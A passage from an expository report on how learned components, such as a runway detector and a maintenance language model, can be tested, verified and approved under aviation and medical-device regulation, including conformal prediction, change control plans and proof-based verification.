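The same detector misses the target of 0.0001 at airport A and meets it at airport B. Low sun causes most of the failures at both. Testers can therefore heavily oversample low sun to get a good estimate of its failure rate, then weight each condition's rate by its share of actual approaches. The same weighting lets them include deliberately difficult cases without distorting the overall estimate.

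Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) worked the idea out in detail in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. Their main example is a small challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes. They divided the square into a 250 by 250 grid of cells, which they estimated from the data to be small enough that each should have only one right answer. They estimated the profile by smoothing the density of the data points. Then they sampled inputs inside each cell, counted the network's errors, and added up the weighted means and variances to get an upper bound on the overall failure probability. The error count within a cell is a statistical version of local robustness, measured against the right answer.

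The method is weakest in cells without data, where Zhao and colleagues took the network's most common prediction as the right answer. They assumed that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. If it were consistently wrong in an empty cell, the estimated failure probability for that cell would be near zero. They were more cautious with cells that contain points of both classes, and counted every input there as a failure.

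The method also does not scale to raw pictures. Splitting the range of each of 40,000 pixels in half produces 2^40,000 cells, a number with more than 12,000 digits. Zhao and colleagues name scalability and the lack of labelled data as difficulties that their work exposed.

In practice, the cells have to come from a few meaningful quantities. *CUBICS* (2026) uses rain, wind and time of day, which define eight cells, and estimates a failure rate for each from observed successes and failures. Its evaluation simulates 5,000 operating cycles of a perception component. The experimenters chose the component's failure rates, setting the highest for rain and strong wind at night. This experiment can check whether the method recovers known rates, but not whether rain, wind and time of day are the right divisions for an actual camera. If a cell mixes easy and hard pictures, its average failure rate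 will be misleading as soon as the mixture changes.

### Searching for faults

Statistical tests estimate how often a system fails, but they are inefficient at finding rare faults. Testers of conventional software look for untested parts of a program by measuring *structural coverage*, the share of the code that their tests have run. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because classifying a single image runs practically all the code.

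*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a substitute called *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the standard 10,000 test pictures covered 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the units. Later criteria are finer. The DeepGauge family, for example, divides the range of values each unit took during training into sections and checks how many of these the tests reach. Huang and colleagues describe the hope that high coverage means testers have exercised more of the network's behaviour and left fewer bugs undetected.

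The toy network in their survey gives a reason for doubt, because a single test achieves the highest possible coverage of its first hidden layer. The input (0, 1) activates every unit in that layer except the second, which no input with values between 0 and 1 can activate because it multiplies its two inputs by 0 and −2.

Experiments on real networks have mostly been discouraging too. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that tests generated to increase coverage exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network's answers towards particular classes. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of different test sets with the number of faults each revealed, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of faults. One criterion,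 based on how far a test's pattern of activity lies from the patterns seen in training, had no significant correlation with faults for any dataset or model in the study. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage was also only weakly related to robustness.

Early studies that used coverage-guided tools found many faults in neural networks. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers a plausible explanation. The tools also searched for small changes to images that would cause errors, and this search probably found the faults regardless of coverage. *Adversarial examples*, inputs altered so that the network gets them wrong, occur throughout the finely divided space that the coverage criteria define, while natural images are sparse in it.

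Coverage-guided tests may still have some use. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that they were less effective than gradient-based attacks, but that retraining on the results of those attacks did not repair the defects the coverage-guided tests had found. Researchers are still working on better coverage criteria, but these have drawn criticism too. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews a criterion that works layer by layer and accounts for the distribution of values. On the present evidence, a coverage percentage should carry little weight in a safety case.

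*Metamorphic testing* can find faults without labelled data. The tester checks whether the outputs for two related inputs are consistent. If the tester mirrors a picture of a runway, the class should stay the same and the marked corners should swap sides. If the tester shifts the picture ten pixels to the left, the corners should move ten pixels to the left too. An inconsistency proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, so testers can use unlabelled flight video.

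A pass is much weaker evidence, since a network that misclassifies a road as a runway will usually misclassify its mirror image the same way. The tester also has to choose relations that hold. Darkening a picture slightly should not change the answer, but darkening it enough hides the runway. A hundred altered versions of one picture do not count as a hundred independent tests in the formula $3/n$.

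### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

The methods so far assess a classifier as it is, while *conformal prediction* changes its output from a single class to a set of classes. The developers choose in advance how often this set may leave out the right class.

The developers first put aside some labelled pictures that played no part in training, say 1,000. For each, they convert the network's scores into proportions that add up to one, and compute one minus the proportion given to the right class. A high result means that the network found the right answer implausible. Next they sort the 1,000 results and pick a threshold. For an error rate $\alpha$ and $n$ calibration pictures, it is the result in position

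$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the product is 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest.

Suppose this threshold is 0.70, and a new picture gets proportions of 0.62 for "runway", 0.33 for "road" and 0.05 for "neither". Subtracting each from one gives 0.38, 0.67 and 0.95. The first two are below the threshold, so the output is the set "runway or road".

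The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new picture is of the same kind as the calibration pictures, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. It falls in one of the first 901 with probability 901/1,001, or just over 90 per cent, and in those cases the set contains the right class. Ties can only raise this figure. The guarantee holds for any network, but a bad one produces large sets.

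The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the 1,001 pictures are equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition, and so do some dependent ones, such as draws without replacement from a fixed collection. Calibration in summer followed by use in winter violates it, as does calibration on frames from a few approaches followed by use on a new one.

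The 90 per cent is also an average over all pictures. If a fifth of the pictures show runways, the prediction sets could contain the right class for every picture without a runway but only half of those with one, and the average would still be 90 per cent. Calibrating each class separately fixes this particular problem but requires more data. The 90 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets too. With 1,000 calibration pictures, the true rate for the set drawn will usually lie between 88 and 92 per cent.

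For safety purposes a 10 per cent error rate is far too high. Lowering it to one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration pictures, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list and the set has to include every class. With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the largest result. If the developers want 95 per cent confidence in the rate for their own calibration set, and still use the largest result as the threshold, they need 29,956 pictures, the same number as for the zero-failure bound. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't reduce the number of pictures needed to show that errors are rare. It is more useful for indicating when the detector's answer is uncertain, since a set such as "runway or road" can prompt the pilot to look. Detecting pictures unlike anything in the calibration data is a separate task, for a runtime monitor.

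### MLEAP's findings on aviation components

MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) was the most direct attempt to find out whether such methods would satisfy an aviation authority. EASA managed the two-year project (EASA, 2024), and Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. They tried methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu).

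The results on data were the least reassuring. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* breaks the question of whether a dataset is complete and representative into more than fifteen factors. None of the tools the consortium tried could isolate even a few of them, and all needed expert interpretation. A basic obstacle is that measuring how well a sample represents the world requires knowing what the world contains and in what proportions. Completeness and representativeness also conflict, because developers have to include extra examples of rare cases for the network to learn them, and the dataset then no longer has the proportions found in use. A separate test set with the right proportions would avoid this conflict, but building one would still require knowing what those proportions are.

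The consortium examined mathematical bounds on generalisation (performance on data not seen in training), which limit the gap between a network's measured error and its error on new data. These bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones, and some of the measures behind them rise when generalisation gets worse. The consortium recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation, conformal prediction and close examination of the errors. The target accuracy for damage detection is 95 per cent, but the system's usefulness depends on which errors make up the other 5 per cent. It may be useful if they mostly involve small scratches, but may not be if they mostly involve lightning strikes.

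The evidence on robustness was better, though formal proofs were still mostly local, except for some models with few inputs. The consortium advises combining proofs with field trials and with statistical tests, which can sample more widely. It considers field trials alone suitable only for less critical uses.

According to the paper, existing methods cover classifiers reasonably well and systems such as speech transcription much less well. Its proposed development process is for supervised models trained offline, and a footnote suggests that others could extend the process to models that keep learning.

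## The case for approving only models whose changes are approved first

Proofs and test counts apply only to the weights for which developers obtained them. Supporters of the most cautious of the three positions therefore want developers to assure each version before it enters use, and an authority to approve in advance either the version or the procedure that will produce it.

### Evidence belongs to a version

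The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, set out the argument in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which does not change in operation, from "learning" AI, its term for continual learners. The designer of a learned system controls the algorithm directly and can finish assuring it before anyone uses it. The designer may also retrain the model on recorded flight data and release an update, but the update has to go through assurance too. For learning AI, the FAA writes that "it is not possible to qualify each version", so assurance has to address the learning itself.

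A runway detector that retrains itself after every landing illustrates the FAA's concern. Testers need 29,956 approaches without a failure to support its target, but each version flies only one approach before the next replaces it. They could instead replay recorded approaches. At ten frames a second and five minutes an approach, that is about 90 million frames. A computer processing 1,000 frames a second would need 25 hours, and a hundred such computers would need about 15 minutes. So "not possible" is partly a judgement about cost, and it may weaken as computing gets cheaper. But testers would have to use the same recordings to judge thousands of successive versions, and some bad versions would pass by luck.

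Assuring the learning itself means showing that the detector will remain acceptable whatever data it receives. According to the FAA, designers would have to build the assurance into the operating environment or make it part of the learning process. For example, a program on the aircraft could test each update and reject those that fail. The FAA also suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, such as a requirement for active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. It gave this work a lower priority and expected it to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years. It thought authorities might agree on common methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years.

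Another reason to approve changes first is that aviation regulation relies on designers to answer for their designs, and the FAA insists that an algorithm cannot be accountable. If an airline's detector learns from the airports where the airline flies, its behaviour depends partly on data the designer never saw. The designer could still accept legal responsibility, but would have little evidence to justify doing so.

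In their 2025 presentation on the draft aviation standard ARP6983 / ED-324, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This scheme has no category for a detector that has changed since it was qualified. They list the restriction to offline learning among their safeguards because it limits risk.

The argument is that an authority has to decide based on what applicants can demonstrate before the aircraft flies, and nobody can yet demonstrate by then that a detector adapting to each airport would make fewer mistakes than a frozen one. It might well make fewer, and none of this shows that continual learners are dangerous.

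### How a fixed model gets through approval

In conventional engineering, designers work down from the requirements for the aircraft to those for each system and item, then test from the items back up to the aircraft, a process usually drawn as a V. A trained network lacks the traceability that the links at the bottom of the V depend on. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, addresses this gap with *learning assurance*, which adds a second V to the diagram to form a W. Its activities are meant to show that developers managed the data and the training well enough for the intended use.

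For the runway detector, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. System engineers write the requirements for the learned component. These include the target of one failure in 10,000 approaches and the conditions under which the detector has to meet it.
2. The developers collect and label pictures, check them against the declared conditions, and divide them into sets for training, for tuning (the validation set) and for the final test.
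3. Before training, they choose the type of network, the training algorithm and the measures by which they will judge the result.
4. They train the network and use the validation set to choose between candidates.
5. They evaluate the chosen network on the test set, which it has never seen, and examine its robustness. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. They convert the trained network into the form that will run on the aircraft. The conversion may involve rounding the weights so that they fit on a small processor.
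7. They check that the converted network still behaves as required, now on the aircraft's own type of computer, and integrate it with the rest of the system.
8. They go back over the data and the learning process independently, to confirm that the data sets were adequate and stayed separate.
9. They verify the finished component against the requirements from the first step.

Steps 6 and 7 address the risk that the network on the aircraft differs from the verified one. EASA treats the trained model and the converted model as separate objects, and developers must produce evidence for both.

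The order of the steps also shows why changing the weights is awkward. If the developers retrain on new pictures, they have to go back to step 2, and every later step then applies to a new model. If they only round the weights differently, they can restart from step 6. To extend the detector to grass runways, they have to go back to the beginning.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's newer draft, EASA calls the declared conditions a "proxy" for the missing traceability. The inspector can no longer tell which rule produced an output, but can confirm that the output occurred within the limits for which the developers gathered evidence.

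EASA distinguishes two sets of limits. The *operational domain* describes the conditions for the whole system, such as daytime approaches to hard runways. The *operational design domain* describes the conditions for the learned component in more detail, and might include the sun's height, image blur and the runway's apparent size in pixels. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) centres learning assurance on these two definitions and the concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system.

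The proxy is weaker than what it replaces. An inspector can read why a line of code meets its requirement, but the network may still fail on a picture inside the declared domain because of something nobody thought to declare, such as a new pattern of runway markings. According to the same blog post, EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learned system's behaviour, and aims for uncertainty that developers have bounded and can manage.

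The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers similar topics but is organised around the safety case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the guidance in 2021. In each of its six stages, developers produce evidence and a written argument that the evidence is sufficient.

The first stage, *safety assurance scoping*, starts from the hazards of the whole system. If the aircraft could descend towards a road, the engineers work out what the detector must do to prevent it. In the second, *safety requirements assurance*, they turn this into requirements that a machine-learning team can test, usually for performance and robustness. In the third, *data management*, developers have to justify that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and they set aside a verification set that the people training the model do not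 use. *Model learning* and *model verification* follow. The last stage, *model deployment*, covers integration and handling wrong outputs or broken assumptions in service.

A reviewer can use the argument from each stage to find where the safety case is weak. If the detector misses runways in low sun, the cause may be a requirement that omitted glare, too few pictures with glare, or a model that did not learn from the pictures it had. Following the method doesn't guarantee that the arguments are true, and a well-organised safety case can still rest on unrepresentative data. An update also requires revisiting at least the stages from model learning onwards, which takes a lot of work.

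### Limits by criticality, and rules still in draft

Authorities do not yet accept this evidence for every function. Aviation has five assurance levels based on the severity of a failure, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). In Issue 02, EASA expected not to accept learned components at levels A and B for the time being. Manufacturers also cannot use the draft of ARP6983 / ED-324 if their hazard assessment calls for level A or B.

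Neither tests nor robustness proofs can yet show that an image network meets the failure rate required at level A, so an authority that accepted one at that level would do so without the necessary evidence. The FAA recommends starting with less critical functions and with aircraft for which society accepts more risk. It says level D may be appropriate for a small drone's systems, even one that could cause loss of control.

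Some uses may need no such approval. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) suggests that software tools used by approved organisations may not require qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. A language model that drafts maintenance instructions could be one such tool if an engineer checks every line, though EASA also warns that people may trust a system's outputs too much.

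Issue 02 covered supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without labels. It assumed that the model was frozen at approval. Two later documents extended EASA's framework. The first was NPA 2025-07, a formal rule proposal issued in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes it as the first step of a rulemaking task, with a second proposal planned for 2026 that would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and EASA intends to add other techniques later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes a further aim, to encourage "controlled experimentation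 with AI in lower-risk areas".

Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 EASA was still moving towards those domain-specific requirements. Approval is still possible in the meantime. EASA has applied its concept papers to individual certification projects through *special conditions*, which are requirements written for a product whose novel features the existing rules do not cover.

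The second document is Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which EASA released on 3 June 2026 for ten weeks of comment. In its announcement, EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. The draft also adds "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

An assurance process can cover reinforcement learning without covering continual learners. A developer can train a controller with rewards in a simulator, freeze it, and submit that version for assurance. The developer then has to justify the simulator and the rewards instead of a set of labelled pictures, but the evidence still concerns one version.

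*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft also covers language models. EASA cautiously leaves open the possibility of approving off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. This caution makes sense because a company that buys a language model usually cannot inspect all its training data, so it cannot carry out the second step of the W as the developers of a runway detector would. Evaluating the finished model has to make up for some of the missing evidence. EASA does not think anyone can currently certify artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do almost any intellectual task.

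The same draft could loosen the limits by criticality. Certifiers have traditionally considered what happens when a component fails, without giving credit for the accidents it prevents. EASA proposes that a system with a demonstrated net safety benefit could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. This would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. A runway detector that prevented more bad landings than it caused might qualify, but its developers would first have to measure how many it prevented and how many it caused.

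ARP6983 / ED-324, the planned industry standard for how manufacturers should develop learned components, is late. *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (Pai, 2023) explained that the committee hoped authorities would endorse it as an acceptable way of complying with their regulations. A first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned to publish in June 2026. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A separate analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

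Until the standard appears, manufacturers and authorities have to agree on much of the evidence project by project. The FAA does this through issue papers, which record the criteria for a single project, and hopes to generalise from them later. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report published in June 2026 on work done between 2021 and 2024, concludes that assurance and certification still need significant advances before such systems can safely take on critical roles. So even the most cautious position has a clear rule about change but no finished methods for approving the first version.

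### Changes approved in advance

An authority that insists on seeing every version can approve a description of the permitted changes and the tests that each new version must pass, rather than review each version from the beginning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through *predetermined change control plans*. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in December 2022. In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI, and it reissued that guidance in August 2025.

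A plan has three parts. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update, with acceptance criteria set in advance. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. Afterwards, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission if it would have needed one without the plan.

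An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. It gives instructions for moving the probe and checks whether the image is good enough for diagnosis. The manufacturer's submission included a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA authorised the software in February 2020, before Congress had legislated on such plans. The plan let the manufacturer improve the algorithms within agreed limits without changing the device's purpose.

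A similar plan for the runway detector might allow the developers to add winter pictures to the training data while keeping the type of network, the three classes and the declared conditions the same. The protocol could require 29,956 approaches without a failure and no loss of accuracy in any season. The impact assessment would consider whether training on snow might make the detector worse at recognising pale concrete in summer. If a new version failed, the aircraft would keep the old one.

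The protocol would also have to limit the number of attempts. A detector that fails exactly once in 10,000 approaches has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. If the developers produce twenty such versions and test each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Each version also needs test data that the developers have not seen. A plan should therefore specify the pass mark, how many versions the developers may submit, and where the new test data will come from.

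The FDA's approach can cover both changes that software makes automatically and those that engineers make by hand. A continual learner could therefore have an approved plan in principle, but its manufacturer would have to specify in advance what the system may learn and how each update will be tested before it takes effect. This is much closer to a series of approved versions than to unrestricted learning in use.

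The European Union's AI Act contains a comparable provision. A high-risk system must undergo a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43, however, changes to a system that keeps learning after it goes on the market, and to its performance, do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased outputs.

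The Act is less strict than the FDA's scheme in one respect. It lets providers of many kinds of high-risk system carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body necessarily approves the planned changes. Providers still document the changes in advance, which makes a later investigation easier. For other systems, such as many medical devices, an independent body takes part in the assessment.

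The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to aircraft indirectly, through EASA's own rules. Article 108 requires those rules to take the requirements into account, which is why EASA wrote NPA 2025-07. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. As adopted, its obligations for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

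All these arrangements require describing a change before it happens. This is feasible for a detector with three outputs but harder for a language model. Retraining a language model to give better answers about engines may also alter its answers about fuel, and nobody can list every topic in advance.

### When the world changes and the model does not

Distribution shift can make a frozen detector less safe. Airports might install a new kind of lighting that causes the network to make errors, or a forest fire might fill the approaches with haze of a colour absent from the training data.

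The FAA replies that developers must consider the range of conditions the system will meet throughout its life, and include them in the first round of assurance. It adds that if conditions later move outside that range, manufacturers should handle this through the aircraft's *continued operational safety* programme, which also covers monitoring and correction of conventional equipment. In-service data can show how well the detector is working and how urgently it needs correcting. EASA likewise tells authorities to ask applicants how they will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment.

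These replies are reasonable for changes that someone can see. They work less well when the detector is confidently wrong, because its scores give no warning. The operator needs a separate check, such as the position check that testers can use to catch wrong labels. For tasks without one, performance could decline for a long time before anyone noticed.

Even after someone notices the problem, the fix has to wait for assurance. The FAA acknowledges that the need to assure each update limits how often developers can release one, and it wants methods for revisions that are "sufficient and proportional". Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 aircraft make four approaches a day each, and new lighting has raised the detector's failure probability to one in 2,000. The developers have an update that fails once in 100,000 approaches if it is good, but once in 200 if the retraining went wrong.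 A test of the update needs roughly 30,000 approaches. Running it on the whole fleet, without letting it influence any landing, would provide them in 75 days.

| Choice | Failures in 75 days if the update is good | Failures in 75 days if it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version during the test | 15 | 15 |
| Release the update at once | 0.3 | 150 |
| Release it at once, and restore the old version after five days if it is bad | 0.3 | 24 |

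If nobody would notice a bad update, releasing an update immediately causes fewer expected failures than waiting for approval only when it has less than about a 10 per cent chance of being bad. If the operator can recognise a bad update and withdraw it within five days, that threshold rises to about 62 per cent. Waiting for approval therefore protects people most when failures are hard to detect, and may cause more failures than it prevents when operators can quickly detect them and reverse the change.

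This comparison treats all failures as equally bad and assumes that five days of them are tolerable. That might be true of a detector that only advises a pilot with a clear view of the runway. But if the detector lands the aircraft without a pilot, a single failure could kill everyone on board, and a regulator would be right to refuse such an experiment.

The authority can also restrict or suspend the function until the update is ready, an option the table omits. Pilots would then land without the detector at airports with the new lighting, so it would cause no failures there. Aviation authorities already restrict conventional equipment in this way. How well this works depends on the fallback. Losing an advisory system is a nuisance, but a pilotless aircraft can't fly without the system that controls it.

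Silent running can shorten the wait without weakening the test. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a provision in EASA's 2026 draft for these "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world data before anyone relies on it. A larger fleet would finish the test sooner, although approaches flown on the same day are not fully independent. Agreeing on a change plan in advance would save more time, because the developers and the authority would not have to negotiate the test after the problem appeared.

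Letting the detector adapt by itself would avoid the wait, but the FAA points out that a learning system may pick up anomalous or inaccurate information and get worse. A detector that retrained on its own labels could label the new lighting as a road, train on that label as if it were correct, and assign it higher confidence after every landing.

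## The case for extending the existing methods to language models

When a language model's weights are frozen, the version developers test is the version people use, which is the condition that matters most to an approval authority. Supporters of extending the existing methods add that the definitions of a property, a proof and a test do not depend on the input being a picture. They see most of the remaining work as adapting the techniques to text.

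### Generating text as repeated classification

Suppose an airline uses a language model to answer engineers' questions about maintenance. The model chooses each token from perhaps 100,000 classes, based on the *context* (the question and the answer so far, up to a maximum length). It always gives the classes the same scores for the same context, apart from rounding differences between computers, so it is a fixed function $f$. If the program chooses tokens partly at random, developers can treat the random numbers as an extra input, which makes the function fixed again.

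Extending the existing methods is easiest to defend for tasks that need only one step. For example, the airline might have the model sort defect reports into "urgent", "routine" and "no fault", and let it answer only with one of three tokens. The model is then an ordinary classifier, and past reports can supply labelled examples, so testers can use the $3/n$ bound and conformal prediction without changes.

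Robustness for text needs a new definition of a small change, because a word can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers often let each word change to a synonym from a list. A ten-word report with five synonyms for each word has $6^{10}$ versions, or about 60 million. A computer that classifies 1,000 versions a second can check them all in about 17 hours, which proves whether any of them changes the classification. Twenty words would take about 116,000 years, so a tool has to bound the scores instead, as it does for pictures.

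Developers can chain such proofs to cover a longer answer. Let $S$ be the set of permitted rewordings of a question, and let $y_1, \dots, y_T$ be the model's answer to the original when the program always picks the highest score. Suppose that at every step $t$

$$f_{y_t}(x', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) > f_j(x', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \quad \text{for every } j \neq y_t \text{ and every } x' \in S.$$

Then every rewording gets the same first token, and therefore the same second token, and so on to the end. The guarantee doesn't weaken with each token, because the proof for each step allows no exceptions.

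This is not quite the property the airline wants. It would count as a violation if two rewordings got correct answers that were phrased differently, while a model that recommended the wrong bolt in identical words every time would pass.

### Error rates over a whole answer

Most evidence about language models is statistical, and statistical guarantees weaken as the answer gets longer. Suppose developers have shown that the model picks a wrong token at most 0.1 per cent of the time. The *union bound* combines the steps by adding their error probabilities. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

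$$P(\text{at least one wrong token}) \le 0.001\,T.$$

If each token has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the union bound on the chance of an error in a 1,000-token answer is 100 per cent, which is true of any model. The guarantee improves a little if we assume that the 0.1 per cent limit holds at each step whenever all the earlier tokens were right. The chance of an answer without a wrong token is then at least $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. To guarantee at most one faulty answer in 10,000 with the union bound, developers would need an error rate of at most one in ten million per token.

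Testers would need about 30 million independently drawn contexts without an error to support that rate. If they tested whole answers instead, they would need about 30,000. Those answers would also contain about 30 million tokens, but only the answers would have to be independent of one another. Dividing the answer into tokens therefore saves no testing. It may also tempt testers to measure errors on human-written text, which is misleading because the model continues its own text in use. After an early mistake, it may be working from a kind of context that the test never included.

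The number of wrong tokens is a poor measure of harm. A repeated word, as in "tighten the the bolt", is harmless. But if the model writes "tighten the bolt to 90 newton metres" when the manual specifies 60, the bolt may shear, even though the sentence is fluent and each token is likely in context. Whether an answer is harmful depends on the whole sequence and on which engine the engineer is servicing.

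If we defined a wrong token as one that completes a harmful passage, we could again treat each step as a classification with a right answer. But this definition would require a rule for deciding which passages are harmful, and the lack of such a rule was the original problem. Testing whole answers is easier in this respect, because a judge has to recognise a bad answer but not define all bad answers in advance.

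### The 2023 programme and its gaps

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) sets out in detail how existing safety methods could be extended to language models. Xiaowei Huang had also led the 2018 survey of deep neural networks. The 2023 survey covers more than 370 references and four kinds of measure: looking for failures and estimating how often they occur, verification, runtime monitoring, and regulation. Developers would try the less demanding methods first, and might attempt proofs only for models that had passed them.

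Of the existing methods, testing needs the least change to apply to language models. Huang and colleagues represent the model as a function $M$ and a human's response as a function $H$. An *oracle*, which is any procedure for judging answers, decides whether $M(x)$ and $H(x)$ are similar enough. The model passes if a large enough share of the test cases satisfies the oracle. If the cases are suitably sampled, testers can then state a limit on the failure rate with a given confidence, as they can for the runway detector.

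The survey names three technical obstacles. The models are too large to analyse from the inside, so testers have to treat them as black boxes. Texts have no natural order, which makes it hard to generate new test cases systematically. The same question can also get different answers, though this matters less for statistical tests, because testers can draw new random numbers with each question and the bound still holds. The oracle, the standard for judging whether an answer is correct, is probably a bigger problem than any of the three. Similarity to a human's answer is a poor standard when the human is wrong or when two good answers have little in common.

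Huang and colleagues describe how researchers had already adapted the main verification techniques from image networks to text. Interval bound propagation can limit how far a text classifier's scores move when words are replaced with synonyms, though one evaluation they cite found that it generalised poorly to other language tasks. DeepT tracks relationships between values, much as linear relaxation does, and can verify transformers against synonym changes. RanMASK adapts randomised smoothing by hiding random words instead of adding noise to pixels, then takes a majority vote over many masked copies. These methods mostly concern classification, such as deciding whether a review is favourable.

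For large language models, Huang and colleagues found a "conspicuous absence of research" on verification. They thought methods that analyse the weights would not work well in practice at that scale, and called for black-box methods instead. They also suggested making the models smaller, for example by rounding the weights or by training a small model to imitate a large one. But a proof about the smaller model would cover only that model, so the airline would have to use it in place of the large one.

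Runtime monitoring had similar gaps. A monitor can flag inputs unlike the training data, but outsiders do not have the training data for most large language models. Researchers also had no agreed definition of an unfamiliar input for a model that generates text.

Later assessments have not been much more encouraging. In the slides *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, Huang lists scale as a challenge for verification, notes that the methods mostly address robustness, and adds that human experts may find it impossible to write a complete specification. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report severe problems of scale and specification when engineers try to verify large general-purpose models directly. They recommend concentrating proofs on components whose correct behaviour can be specified.

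### What cheap proofs change

Since 2023, however, AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes work at the level of mathematics olympiads. General models have also kept improving quickly.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that proving even fairly simple properties of software took highly specialised labour, and suggested that AI could do much of it. If AI takes over more of this labour, a shortage of experts becomes a weaker reason not to attempt proofs about AI systems.

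A mathematical proof usually rests on ideas that a person can follow, but nobody has a comparable explanation of why a particular network's margin stays above zero. That margin depends on millions of numbers learned in training. In the worst case, a verification tool must examine $2^n$ combinations for $n$ undecided units. Software that ran 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more units in the same time, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Computers already do this search, so lowering the cost of mathematicians' work would not remove the limit.

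AI agents could still help with the rest of the work, as the AI-assisted development of Vibecheck suggests. They might discover tighter bounds for attention and prove that these hold for any weights. They could also write the independent proof-checking programs that the organisers of the verification competition want.

A proof also needs a statement to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line: if $n$ is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$. A reader who trusts the proof checker needs to understand only that line and the definitions behind it. We have no equivalent line for "never give an engineer dangerous advice". If developers write a poor substitute, agents will quickly and correctly prove the substitute instead of the requirement the developers intended.

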